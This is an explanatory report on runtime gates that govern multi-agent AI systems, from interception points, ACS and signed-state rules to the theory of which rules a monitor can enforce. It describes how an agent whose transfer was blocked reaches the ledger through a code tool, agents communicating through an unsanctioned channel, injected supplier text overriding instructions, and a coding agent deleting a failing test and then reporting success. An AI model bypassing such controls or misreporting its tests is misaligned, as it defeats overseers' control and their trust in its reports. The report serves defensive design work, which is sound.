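# Runtime rules for multi-agent AI systems: what can be enforced and what cannot

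## What runtime rules are and what they act on

A runtime rule for AI agents is a restriction that software outside the agents applies to their actions while they work. An AI agent here is a program, usually run on a large language model, that chooses its own actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that query a database, send an email, move money or start another program. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that hand work to one another or draw on the same resources. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) lists refunds, seat reservations, cloud server operations and financial transfers among the tasks that agents now carry out. Many of these effects are hard to reverse, so a rule has to block a harmful action before it takes effect to prevent the damage rather than just record it.

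Language-model agents work in a loop, which *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) divides into four steps. The model reads its context, which contains the task, the earlier steps and any retrieved data. It proposes an action as a structured call that names a tool and its parameters. An execution layer runs the call, and the result is added to the context for the next round. Nobody writes the order of the calls in advance, and the same agent can take different steps on different runs of the same task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports runs of a few steps to thousands. A developer therefore has no single behaviour to verify before deployment, and a rule has to work on each proposed step as it arises.

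### Actions, messages, traces and the gate

An action is a step with an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, an email, a database write or the start of another agent. A message is text or data that one agent hands to another. Messages carry instructions as well as information, so they shape what the receiver does next. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) therefore inspects messages and handoffs between agents alongside tool calls, and describes every such event by its type, sender, receiver, content and observable context.

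The trace is the recorded sequence of actions and messages in a run. When agents work at the same time, this sequence is only a partial order. For example, the trace shows that a payment followed the request for it, but it may not show which of two payments on separate machines came first. Shared state is data or resources that several agents can read or change, such as a ledger, file store or budget.

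The gate is the component outside the agents that allows, blocks, alters or escalates an action before it takes effect. Escalating means passing the decision to someone else, normally a person. A gate governs only the actions that reach it, and when every covered action does, engineers call this complete mediation. It also enforces only the rules that somebody has written down. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a rule language for agents, states that the monitor cannot enforce an intended requirement if the installed policy lacks it.

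### A purchasing system and its three rules

A hypothetical company buys its supplies through eight agents. A planner splits orders into jobs, six buyers find suppliers and pay them, and a mail agent handles correspondence. The agents share a ledger that holds $10,000, and the company wants to keep the balance at $2,000 or more. The agents have four tools. `transfer` moves money out of the ledger, `send_email` sends a message to an outside address, `write_record` adds or changes an entry in the company's shared records, and `start_agent` launches another agent. Email leaves the company through two servers, called gateways, and the company allows a combined total of 100 emails an hour through them.

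The hourly limit on email is a cap, a rule that limits how much the agents do. Caps can apply to calls, money, running agents or tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). To apply the email cap, the gate needs a count that covers both gateways.

The $2,000 floor is a state-change limit, a rule that restricts which values shared state may take, or how far and how fast it may change. To enforce the floor, the gate needs the current balance and information about any other transfer under way.

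A veto blocks a particular action because of its content, its author or what came before it. For example, the company might forbid transfers to any account outside its list of approved suppliers. The gate can enforce this rule using only the proposed call and the list.

Different kinds of rule can have the same effect for a while. As long as money only leaves the ledger, an $8,000 cap on total spending and a $2,000 floor on the balance allow the same transfers. Once a supplier refunds $3,000, the buyers can spend that money again under the floor but not under the cap. Whoever writes the rule has to know which of the two the company meant.

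The kind of rule also doesn't determine how much history the gate must store. Peng separates stateless policies, which depend only on the request, from stateful ones, which also depend on facts that change as the system runs. A maximum of 10 credits per transfer is stateless, while a maximum on a team's spending over 24 hours is stateful because it depends on earlier transfers. Similarly, a veto on a payee is stateless, while a veto on outside email after an agent has read confidential prices is stateful.

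### One action on its way through the gate

Suppose the ledger stands at $3,000 and a buyer proposes a transfer of $800 to an approved supplier. The execution layer holds the call and passes it to the gate. The gate looks up the balance, calculates that the transfer would leave $2,200, finds the supplier on the list and allows the call. The money moves, the gate records the transfer in the trace, and a confirmation is added to the buyer's context. If the buyer had proposed $1,200, the transfer would have left $1,800, and the gate would have blocked it. The ledger would have stayed at $3,000, and the buyer would have received a reason for the refusal, which it could have used to propose a smaller order.

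*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives this cycle a compact notation. Let *s* be the current state, *t* the proposed tool call and Δ the function that predicts the next state, so that *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy Π maps each state to Allow or Block. If Π(*s′*) = Block, the monitor discards *s′* and keeps *s*; otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Because the monitor checks a predicted state, it can apply a correct rule and still let a violation through if the prediction is wrong.

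In practice, gates do more than allow or block events. Kachuee and colleagues use four responses: allow the event, allow it but send the agent corrective feedback, pause it until the user confirms, or block it. When checks disagree, the strictest response applies. An allowed action can still fail; for example, a bank may reject a transfer that the gate let through. In *Agenra*, such an attempt still counts against the quota, because the monitor may never receive the result.

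### What sets runtime rules apart from other safeguards

The company could instruct its buyers, in their prompts, to leave $2,000 in the ledger. An agent with this instruction is, as Kaptein and colleagues put it, statistically less likely to overspend, but nothing stops the transfer if the model proposes it anyway, whether through a misreading or because a supplier's email contains text that overrides the instruction. Similarly, Muruaga argues that a line in the prompt telling the agent to ask before deleting is not equivalent to an approval step in a component that the model cannot bypass.

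Training acts earlier still, on the model's general tendencies. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, says that training shapes an agent's disposition, whereas runtime rules determine what it may do regardless of that disposition. He regards them as complements, which seems right. If agents were badly trained, a gate in front of them would constantly have to refuse their actions, and every gap in its rules would matter more.

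A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. These limits normally stay the same whatever the agent has done before. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why that can be insufficient. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, then copies a sensitive inventory file into the report and runs the same upload command again. A sandbox with fixed limits must either allow both uploads or block both. The rule in the example permits uploads of public files only, and the system carries the label "sensitive" along with the copied data, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. The Tether system combines such rules with sandboxing. It runs each command in a disposable sandbox to observe its effects, and commits those effects only if the rules permit them.

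Ordinary access control has the same limitation as the fixed sandbox. An agent permitted to read a database and send email can leak the database, and a permission table cannot distinguish that use from an innocent one.

Review after the event works from the trace. It can find patterns that no rule covers, but it comes too late to undo some actions, such as sending an email, though others, such as a ledger entry, can be corrected. Ghoroghi adopts two terms from research on norms for artificial agents to describe this difference. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by construction, while enforcement detects a violation and imposes a sanction. A gate that blocks actions is regimentation, though this report follows common engineering usage and says that a gate "enforces" its rules. Human approval before an action is one of the outcomes a rule can produce, so it belongs with the gate rather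 than with later review. Kaptein and colleagues warn against treating human approval as a substitute for rules, since a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can read carefully.

### Where the idea comes from

Runtime rules have their oldest origin in the security of shared computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined for the US Air Force how users with different clearances could share one machine, even if a malicious user wrote programs to subvert the operating system. This work made the reference monitor known, a mechanism that checks every access to data, that programs cannot tamper with, and that is small enough for people to analyse in full. Research on artificial agents arrived at rules separately, as a way to coordinate agents. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) proposed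 laws for communities of programs, and *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) illustrated them with robots on marked paths. If every robot keeps to the right, there are no head-on collisions, and the robots need neither a central controller nor negotiation. This guarantee depends on every programmer obeying the law, which nothing in the scheme enforces. Later systems known as electronic institutions added software that admits agents and applies sanctions to them.

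Around 2000, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* described exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements whose every violation shows at some finite point of the trace. Rule languages for language-model agents arrived with *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), whose rules specify a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. Commercial products now work similarly. *guardscope* (2026) describes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which makes a policy decision on every tool call, and names general policy languages, such as Rego and Cedar, in which companies write their rules. Ghoroghi complains that this recent work rebuilds parts of the older multi-agent theory largely without reference to it, and without its impossibility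 theorems. The complaint applies less to security research, where Sistla and colleagues, for example, build explicitly on Anderson's reference monitor.

### Why several agents are harder to govern than one

If two buyers each propose an $800 transfer at the same moment while the ledger stands at $3,000, the gate checks both against that balance, projects $2,200 each time and allows both. Each check is correct when the gate makes it, but the ledger ends at $1,400. Peng calls this failure stale authorization and gives a version that is harder to spot. A team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each transfer 1 credit from different accounts. A system that looks only for competing writes to the same account finds no conflict, yet the team has now spent 11. Separate counters cause a similar problem. If two email gateways each count only their own traffic, both can forward 60 emails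 in an hour and show a count well under 100, though the total is 120. Records are also at risk, since concurrent writes to ungoverned shared state can combine into a state that no agent intended, as *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in such systems, notes.

Delegation adds the question of whose authority an action uses. When the planner starts a buyer, it passes on part of its own authority. In Muruaga's scheme, infrastructure outside the model gives the buyer only the permissions that both the planner and the buyer's role have, and spending ceilings can only fall from one agent to the next. Lower ceilings alone do not limit the agents' combined spending. Six buyers with $2,000 each could spend $12,000, but only $8,000 can be spent before the ledger reaches its floor, so the gate must also track their combined spending.

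Technical permissions may also let an agent do more than its assigned task covers. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies two agents that prepare separate software releases on a shared platform. Each owns one pipeline, a sequence of jobs it must complete before a deadline. The agents compete for the same machines, and their shared role lets either one cancel any pipeline. An action counts as a violation if the platform permits it, the agent does not own the resource, and the action changes something that belongs to the other agent. The purchasing system has the same weakness wherever `write_record` lets one buyer overwrite another's order. A gate can catch this only if it has a record of which buyer owns each order.

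Some harmful outcomes result from the combined actions of several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that keeps an information barrier between an advisory agent and a trading agent. The advisory agent reads restricted data on a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone. The same thing could happen among the buyers with a supplier's confidential quote. One buyer reads the quote and summarises it for the planner, the planner includes the summary in a brief, and the mail agent sends the brief to a rival supplier. A gate that keeps a separate trace for each agent would record only a permitted read, two routine messages and a permitted email.

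Joining the traces helps only where the gate has access to the agents' actions. Kachuee and colleagues distinguish agents whose runtime lets a gate inspect and stop their tool calls from opaque ones, such as a vendor's service that accepts requests and returns answers. If the company rented its mail agent from a vendor, the gate could check the planner's brief to the agent, but it could check what the agent did with that brief only if the email still left through the company's own gateways.

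## Where to intercept actions so that no route is missed

The question of where to put the gate applies to every action, not just the rented mail agent's. There are six possible places between the text that a model reads and the resource that an action changes. An earlier gate has more context, but there are more ways around it.

### Six places for a gate

The earliest place to check is the prompt, the text that software assembles for the model before each step. A check here can remove a supplier's email that contains suspicious instructions, but it doesn't show what the model will do with the rest. The next place is the model's output, where a check covers the proposed tool call and any text around it. At both points, companies often use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise things such as injected instructions or personal data. Microsoft points out that a classifier often receives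 an isolated piece of text, without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read.

A check on messages between agents can stop a confidential quote before it reaches the planner, but it also has to verify who sent the message. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers its Agent Governance Toolkit, gives 1 to 3 milliseconds for verifying a signature and 10 to 50 milliseconds for the first contact between two agents. Evaluating a rule takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from identity checks and network traffic.

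A gate at the tool call receives a tool name and parameters in a fixed format, which suits rules about payees, amounts and recipients. However, the parameters may reveal little about what the call will do. The effect of a `transfer` with an amount and an account is fairly clear, but a call that passes a program to a code tool could do almost anything the tool's permissions allow.

A network gateway runs outside the agent's process, so the agent's code can't simply skip it, but a write to a database on the same machine doesn't pass through it. The last place to intercept an action is the resource itself. The ledger's database can refuse any write that would leave less than $2,000, whichever agent or program sends it. But the database receives only a debit and an account number, not the conversation that led to them.

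| Place | What the gate can observe | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Task, retrieved data and earlier steps | What the model will do with them | A check before every model call; false blocks on harmless text |
| Model output | Proposed calls and surrounding text | The effects of a call once it runs | A check after every model call |
| Message between agents | Sender, receiver and content | Other channels; what the receiver does next | Identity checks; access to every agent's messages |
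| Tool call | Tool, parameters and calling agent | Effects that the parameters don't reveal | Connecting every tool to the gate |
| Network gateway | Destination, volume and unencrypted content | Local actions; often the agent's reasons and history | Decrypting traffic; linking it to particular agents |
| Resource | Every read or write, and the current value | Earlier messages and the source of the data | A separate rule in each resource, which the company must control |

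In general, a rule should be enforced as close to the resource as possible, at a point where the information needed to check it is available. The ledger can enforce the $2,000 floor because the check requires only the balance and the amount. The mail server can't by itself enforce a ban on outside email after an agent has read confidential prices, because it doesn't have the agent's history. That rule has to be enforced at the tool call, or the gate has to attach a label that travels with the email.

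### Complete mediation and faithful observation

A gate's guarantees hold only if no covered action can bypass the gate (complete mediation) and the facts the gate uses are still true when the action takes effect (faithful observation).

The floor shows why both are necessary. Let *b* be the balance and *a* the amount of a proposed transfer. The gate allows the transfer only if *b* − *a* ≥ 2,000. The ledger starts at $10,000, and every allowed transfer leaves at least $2,000, so by induction the balance never falls below the floor. This argument assumes complete mediation, meaning that nothing outside the gate lowers the balance, and faithful observation, meaning that *b* is the ledger balance at the moment the money moves. The two simultaneous $800 transfers described earlier violate the second assumption, even though both pass through the gate.

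Published guarantees assume similar conditions. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, describe a system for cloud infrastructure in which the model submits a structured proposal with a justification, and a separate control layer decides whether to carry it out. They assume "closed execution", meaning that every change of state goes through this layer, and that the layer has complete context for its decisions. In their benchmark, policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and consistency checks rejected the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. These figures cover only the proposals the layer received, so they would not include a change that reached the infrastructure by another route.

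Faithful observation depends largely on where the gate gets its facts. In He and Yu's system, the model works from a version of the system state without identifying details such as exact IP addresses, while the policy rules use the true state. A purchasing gate should similarly read the balance from the ledger and the payee from the supplier list, not from the buyer's claims. The gate's own log can also give a wrong balance. Microsoft notes that its toolkit records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. A gate that subtracted every allowed transfer in its log would include those the bank rejected, so its balance would be too low and it would begin to block permitted orders.

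### How one uncovered route voids a correct rule

Suppose the company gives its buyers a fifth tool, `run_code`, so they can compare price lists. The tool runs any Python program a buyer writes, on a machine that stores a password for the ledger's database. The gate correctly checks every `transfer` against the floor.

A ledger holds $3,000. A buyer proposes a transfer of $1,500, and the gate blocks it. The buyer then writes a program that debits the database directly. No rule covers `run_code`, so the program runs and the balance falls to $1,500. This can happen even if the buyer isn't hostile, because an agent that treats the refusal as a technical fault may look for another way to finish its task.

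The company can take the password off the machine, so that only the gate can write to the ledger, or it can make the database refuse any write that leaves less than $2,000. Searching programs for ledger commands would help little, because a program can assemble a command from pieces or start another program.

To find such routes in advance, engineers can work backwards from the resource. For the ledger, they would list every password and account that can write to it, then every agent and program that holds one. `write_record` belongs on the list if the ledger is among the company's shared records. `start_agent` also belongs there if a new agent can start work without going through the gate. Passwords and keys that still work after a task ends also create routes. Microsoft says its toolkit neither tracks which keys an agent holds nor revokes them when the agent moves to another task.

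Where the gate runs also matters. Microsoft's toolkit enforces its rules inside the Python interpreter that runs the agent's code. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent, together with the gate, in a separate container (an isolated environment on the machine). This limits the harm a bypass can do outside the container, but the container doesn't separate the gate from the agent.

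Messages can also take routes that nobody listed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned channel in July. Even if every such channel were closed, agents could still hide information in permitted messages, and no interception point would fully prevent that.

### Two designs with fixed interception points

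Developers who build their own gates tend to scatter the checks. Microsoft describes rules spread across prompts, application code and hooks, the points where an agent framework lets developers insert their own code. Because each framework has its own hooks, a company that uses several frameworks has to rewrite the same policy for each one. General policy engines such as Rego and Cedar avoid that problem, but they don't define when in an agent's loop to apply a rule or what information to collect for it.

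To fill this gap, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June. A company writes a single file, the manifest, that assigns policies to eight points in an agent's run: start-up, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output, and shutdown. At each point, the software that runs the agent (the host) sends ACS a snapshot of the situation. According to the project's documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, ACS then returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate, or transform, which replaces the content with an altered version, such as a redacted email. In one of Microsoft's examples, a policy bars an email agent from writing to outside recipients, and hosts written in two programming languages get the same verdict from the same manifest.

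Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that ACS makes the decision but the host enforces it. ACS therefore cannot guarantee on its own that every action is checked or that the host accurately reports what is happening. If the host runs a tool without calling ACS first, no check takes place. ACS also keeps no memory between calls, so the snapshot it receives from the host must contain every fact that a rule needs. To limit the six buyers' combined spending, the host would have to include their total in each snapshot.

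None of the eight points is specific to messages between agents, although the wider toolkit does check such messages. None is at the network or the resource either. Aviatrix, a firewall vendor that tried a private preview, says in a statement that Microsoft published that a shared standard is only as strong as the layer that enforces it. Aviatrix has a product to sell, but its claim applies to any host.

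In June 2026 ACS was still a public preview. Microsoft had made it the policy layer of version 5.0 of the toolkit and warned that its interfaces and manifest format could change before general release. The toolkit's copy already differed from the original specification, including in how it handles altered content, even though the format is meant to be portable. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), the programme entry for a December conference talk, presents ACS as an open specification that carries an agent's requirements into production.

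IBM's design for CUGA, a general-purpose agent for business tasks, has five checkpoints. An Intent Guard screens requests before the agent makes a plan, and a Playbook adds guidance to the system prompt. At the tool call, a Tool Guide governs how the agent uses its tools, and Tool Approvals refer high-risk actions to a person. An Output Formatter filters and structures the final response. The Playbook can only steer the model, so a hard limit such as the $2,000 floor would have to go at the tool call. IBM has presented the system as a demo with a healthcare scenario. It is a policy layer for one agent and has a narrower aim than ACS, which IBM and other companies have tried.

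### Why rules weaken as agents pass them on

If a rule isn't built into a gate, it exists only in the agents' memory and messages. Suppose the planner's instructions say to keep at least $2,000 in the ledger and pay only approved suppliers. The planner tells a buyer to pay approved suppliers and watch the budget. The buyer starts a helper agent and asks it to pay an invoice today. The helper makes the payment without ever having been told about the $2,000 minimum, even though no agent decided to drop it.

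Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this process constraint drift. In their view, a rule keeps its force only if the system can consult it when an agent acts, it stays attached to the permission the agent uses, the system can test the action's effects against it, and the records later show why the system allowed the action. A rule drifts once any of these conditions starts to fail. Summaries can drop a rule, and delegation can turn permission to read into permission to edit. Agents can put secrets into internal messages, or leave a log that records a deletion but not who authorised it. Pressure to succeed can also weaken a rule, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass.

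Their remedy moves the rule out of the conversation. A governance layer outside the agents turns each rule *k* into a signed record:

ρₖ = Sign(*k*, H(*c*ₖ), predₖ, scopeₖ, priorityₖ, ttlₖ, νₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the text of the rule, and H(*c*ₖ) is its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. predₖ is the test that software runs, and scopeₖ defines where the rule applies. The remaining terms settle conflicts with other rules, set an expiry time and give the version number. The layer combines the active rules with the agents' permissions, remaining budgets, sensitivity labels and revoked permissions to form the current state. It hashes that state together with the latest hash of the audit log, signs the result, and sends it to the agents and their tools.

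An agent that wants to take a critical action submits the proposal with its copy of the digest, its delegated permission and supporting evidence. The layer works out what the action would read, write, delete or disclose. It then runs these checks:

1. The digest matches the current state.
2. The permission is valid and covers the action's effects.
3. Sensitive data stays within permitted channels.
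4. The action passes the test for every active rule.
5. The evidence supports the action.

The layer blocks the action if any check fails, and it logs every decision. Suppose the company raises the floor to $3,000 during a run. The helper agent's old digest no longer matches, so the agent cannot pay until it gets a new one. The layer then tests the payment against the new floor.

Applied literally, the scheme would slow down a busy system. The digest includes the log's fingerprint, which changes after every decision, so six buyers working at once would keep making one another's digests out of date. This would prevent approvals based on an old balance but cause frequent retries.

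Li and colleagues argue that every critical action that takes effect has passed all the checks. Their argument assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, that every critical action goes through the layer, and that each rule's test is sound for the effects the layer works out. The assumptions about coverage and effects again require complete mediation and faithful observation. Signed state would have delivered the floor to the helper agent, but it would not have stopped the buyer's `run_code` program. The scheme also can't turn every instruction into a test. For a request such as "be careful with this data", Li and colleagues allow written policy, human review or escalation.

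### Checking final outputs against checking each step

To measure what a check on final outputs misses, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. The runs cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and record three channels: final outputs, messages between agents, and writes to shared memory. One condition filtered only the final outputs. Another used a reduced version of the governance layer to check each recorded transition on all three channels against a disclosure policy and redact whatever the policy forbade. The table gives the leakage rates.

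| Condition | Final outputs | Messages | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on final outputs | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on each transition | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Both defences reduced leaks in the final outputs to 2.9%, but the output filter barely changed the overall leakage rate. So a filter on the purchasing company's outgoing email would not show that a confidential quote had already spread among the buyers.

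The replay doesn't show how live agents would behave, because the recorded agents could not react to a redaction. Live agents might rephrase the message, ask for the missing data again or fail at the task. The reduced system also left out delegated permissions, so the results cover only leaks and audit records.

Li and colleagues also used the same data to compare redaction policies on runs they had set aside for testing, and required forbidden exposure to stay below 2%. The strictest policy exposed nothing forbidden, but it redacted so much that none of the permitted information remained in the final outputs. A balanced policy kept all the permitted information, with forbidden exposure of 1.7%.

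### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash, time out or lose its connection to the ledger. If it fails open, the agents keep working but their actions go unchecked until it recovers, so an attacker who can overload the gate can bypass every rule. If it fails closed, all actions stop until the gate recovers. This keeps the rules in force, but a fault in one component can halt all eight agents, perhaps after a buyer has placed an order and before it has paid.

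ACS fails closed. If an error occurs during evaluation, it returns a denial, and if a policy calls for human approval but no approval service is available, Microsoft requires the host to block the action. A crashed process returns no verdict, so the host must also treat a missing verdict as a denial.

Failing closed doesn't help if the gate has no rules to apply. As Microsoft documented it in May 2026, before the announcement of ACS, the toolkit denied an action if an error occurred during evaluation, but allowed every action if nobody had loaded a policy. In Microsoft's example, a developer installs the toolkit but forgets the policy files, and the dashboard still shows the agents as "governed". A strict mode instead blocks every action that no rule explicitly permits. This protects against forgotten files, but requires somebody to anticipate every legitimate action.

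The company can choose a different response to an outage for each kind of action. Agents can keep reading public price lists with little risk, but `transfer` and `send_email` should stop because the company may be unable to reverse their effects. Staff can make urgent payments by hand in the meantime. Those payments also lower the balance, so the gate has to reread the ledger before it allows another transfer.

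## Testing whether a rule can be enforced at all

A gate can cover every route to the ledger, read the true balance and fail closed, and still be unable to enforce a particular rule. "Every payment must eventually have a confirmation" sounds no harder than the $2,000 floor, but no gate can guarantee it. Before writing code for a draft rule, its author can ask five questions:

1. Does every violation show at a finite point in the run?
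2. Can the gate stop the event that causes the violation?
3. Can the gate observe everything the rule depends on?
4. Can software compute whether the condition holds?
5. Does the rule apply to each run on its own, rather than to a comparison of runs?

The theory behind these questions gives "enforce" a strict meaning. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018), using terms from earlier work, calls an enforcer sound if it always upholds the rule, and transparent if it leaves a system that already complies alone. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A gate that blocks every payment upholds the rule on confirmations, because there is nothing left to confirm. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) shows that a monitor that may delete any action can uphold every rule that permits a run with no actions, by letting nothing through.

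If the answer to any of the five questions is no, a gate can't be both sound and transparent for that rule. The company then has to accept missing some violations or blocking some legitimate actions, or write a different rule.

### Does every violation show at a finite point?

Let σ be a trace, which may be finite or go on forever, and let a rule *P* be the set of traces it permits. Endless traces matter because a purchasing system has no planned last step. *P* is a safety property if every forbidden trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

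for every σ ∉ *P* there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run σ. It is a bad prefix if every run that begins with it breaks the rule. Under the $2,000 minimum balance, a transfer that leaves $1,800 completes a bad prefix. Even if a refund raises the balance an hour later, the run has still broken the rule.

*P* is a liveness property if every finite trace can still turn out to comply:

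for every finite σ there is a continuation τ such that στ ∈ *P*

"Every supplier's question eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. However long a supplier has waited, an answer could still come.

Many draft rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Pay each invoice exactly once" forbids a second payment (safety) and requires a first one (liveness). Any rule about single runs can be split this way, so the rule's author can give the safety part to the gate and handle the rest by other means. Cassar describes a similar division, in which monitors enforce the parts of a requirement that can be enforced and engineers verify the other parts before deployment.

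Schneider explained why a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. His monitor watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break the policy. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances, so it must evaluate each run on its own. If a finite run breaks the policy, the monitor must reject it and all its continuations immediately, even if a later step would repair it, because the program might halt before taking that step. The monitor also has to act at a particular step, so every run it rejects must be rejectable after finitely many steps. Together, these constraints define a safety property.

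One of Schneider's examples is a rule for electronic commerce: once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule because any other step by the seller is a visible violation. But the seller can comply by doing nothing. A monitor can't enforce the stronger rule that payment guarantees service, because that rule has no bad prefix.

### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

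Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt a program. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied the edit automaton, a more powerful monitor that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. It can report to the program that an action has succeeded while holding that action in a buffer, then release the buffered actions once the whole sequence complies with the rule. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

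A rule might require every run that takes an action to eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only halt the program never reaches a point where a violation is certain. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding every action until the program writes the record, then releasing them all. If the program never writes the record, none of the actions take effect, and a run with no actions complies with the rule.

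With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. The monitor can release actions only at points where the output so far is valid, so a valid endless run must keep reaching such points. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. Outside this class, edit automata can enforce rules only in a corner case where a single valid continuation remains and the monitor can produce it without the program.

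Overlapping tasks can take a rule out of this class. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that opens resources 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and so on. The program eventually closes everything it opens, but at least one resource is always open, so the monitor can never release the whole buffer. The same could happen with the six buyers if every payment needs its own confirmation, because whenever one buyer confirms a payment, another may already have started a new one.

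Holding actions back also fails if someone needs their results before the monitor can approve them. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. Payments have the same problem if a buyer's confirmation has to include the bank's receipt number. The buyer can't confirm until the money has moved, and the monitor won't release the money until the buyer confirms.

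### Why no gate can guarantee a confirmation

Most important actions in the purchasing system are hard to reverse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, studies a gate that must decide on each such action before it takes effect. The gate can allow the action, block it or replace it with another. It decides based on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts from outside, such as whether a payee is on the approved list. The gate is called transparent if it never blocks or changes any step of a compliant run.

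Theorem 1 of the preprint states that such a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property that the gate can represent. To represent a rule, the gate must be able to recognise the rule's bad prefixes using its memory, its tests and the outside facts. In Ray's model, the memory has a finite set of control states, a limited number of stored values, and counters, such as one for each payee. The theorem excludes rules that forbid every run.

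One direction is proved by constructing a gate that follows the trace as it grows and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. This gate upholds the rule and never blocks an action in a compliant run.

For the other direction, suppose the rule isn't a safety property. Then some forbidden endless run has no bad prefix, so at every step it could still turn into a compliant run. Suppose the agents propose this run one step at a time. At each step, the history and the proposal match the beginning of some compliant run. The gate must not disturb compliant runs, so it allows every step, and the entire forbidden run gets through.

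This argument does not work with Ray's definition of soundness, which requires only that no bad prefix takes effect. The rule on confirmations has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound. The proof works if soundness instead requires the resulting run itself to comply, as Ligatti and colleagues define it.

The payment rule is Ray's own example of what lies outside the limit. In its simplest form, every payment must have a later confirmation, and one confirmation can cover several payments. Suppose a buyer proposes a transfer of $800. In one possible future the buyer confirms it, and in another it never does. The gate has the same information in both cases:

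- If the gate allows the transfer, the money is gone, and the run breaks the rule if no confirmation follows.
- If the gate blocks the transfer, it has disturbed a run that would have complied.
- If the gate substitutes a different action, it also disturbs the compliant run, while an equivalent payment leads back to the original choice.

An edit automaton could enforce this simple form by holding payments back until a confirmation arrives, but only if payments can wait. Randomising the gate's decisions doesn't help, because Ray shows that a random gate must still allow every compliant run with probability one, so the same argument applies.

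If the confirmation is meant to have a second agent check the payment, the company may be able to avoid the problem by requiring an approval before the transfer instead. "No payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by refusing any transfer that has no approval in the trace.

If the confirmation must come afterwards, the company can add a deadline. "Every payment must have a confirmation within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation is certain once the deadline passes without a confirmation. The gate can detect the violation and alert staff, but it can't make the buyer confirm or stop time from passing. Schneider found the same problem with a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. If the limit is counted in execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

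The purchasing system could use the same device. Suppose a buyer may take at most 20 further actions before it confirms a payment. After the twentieth, the gate blocks everything except the confirmation. The rule now holds in every run, but if the buyer never confirms, it stalls and the payment stays unconfirmed.

### Can the gate stop the event?

A gate can't block many kinds of events, such as the tick of a clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé also classify actions by whether the monitor can add them itself, which gives four kinds of action.

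| Kind of action | Can the gate block it? | Can the gate add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | A routine entry in the company's records |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | An email that only the mail agent can write |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before the next request |
| Observable | No | No | A fee that the bank deducts |

Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, provides a condition for such cases. An event that the gate can't block must never turn a permitted trace into a forbidden one. In symbols, if *u* is a permitted finite trace and *e* is an uncontrollable event that can follow it, then *ue* must also be permitted. Khoury and Hallé show that a monitor that can only observe can enforce only a rule that nothing can violate. They also show that giving a monitor more control over an action never makes an enforceable rule unenforceable.

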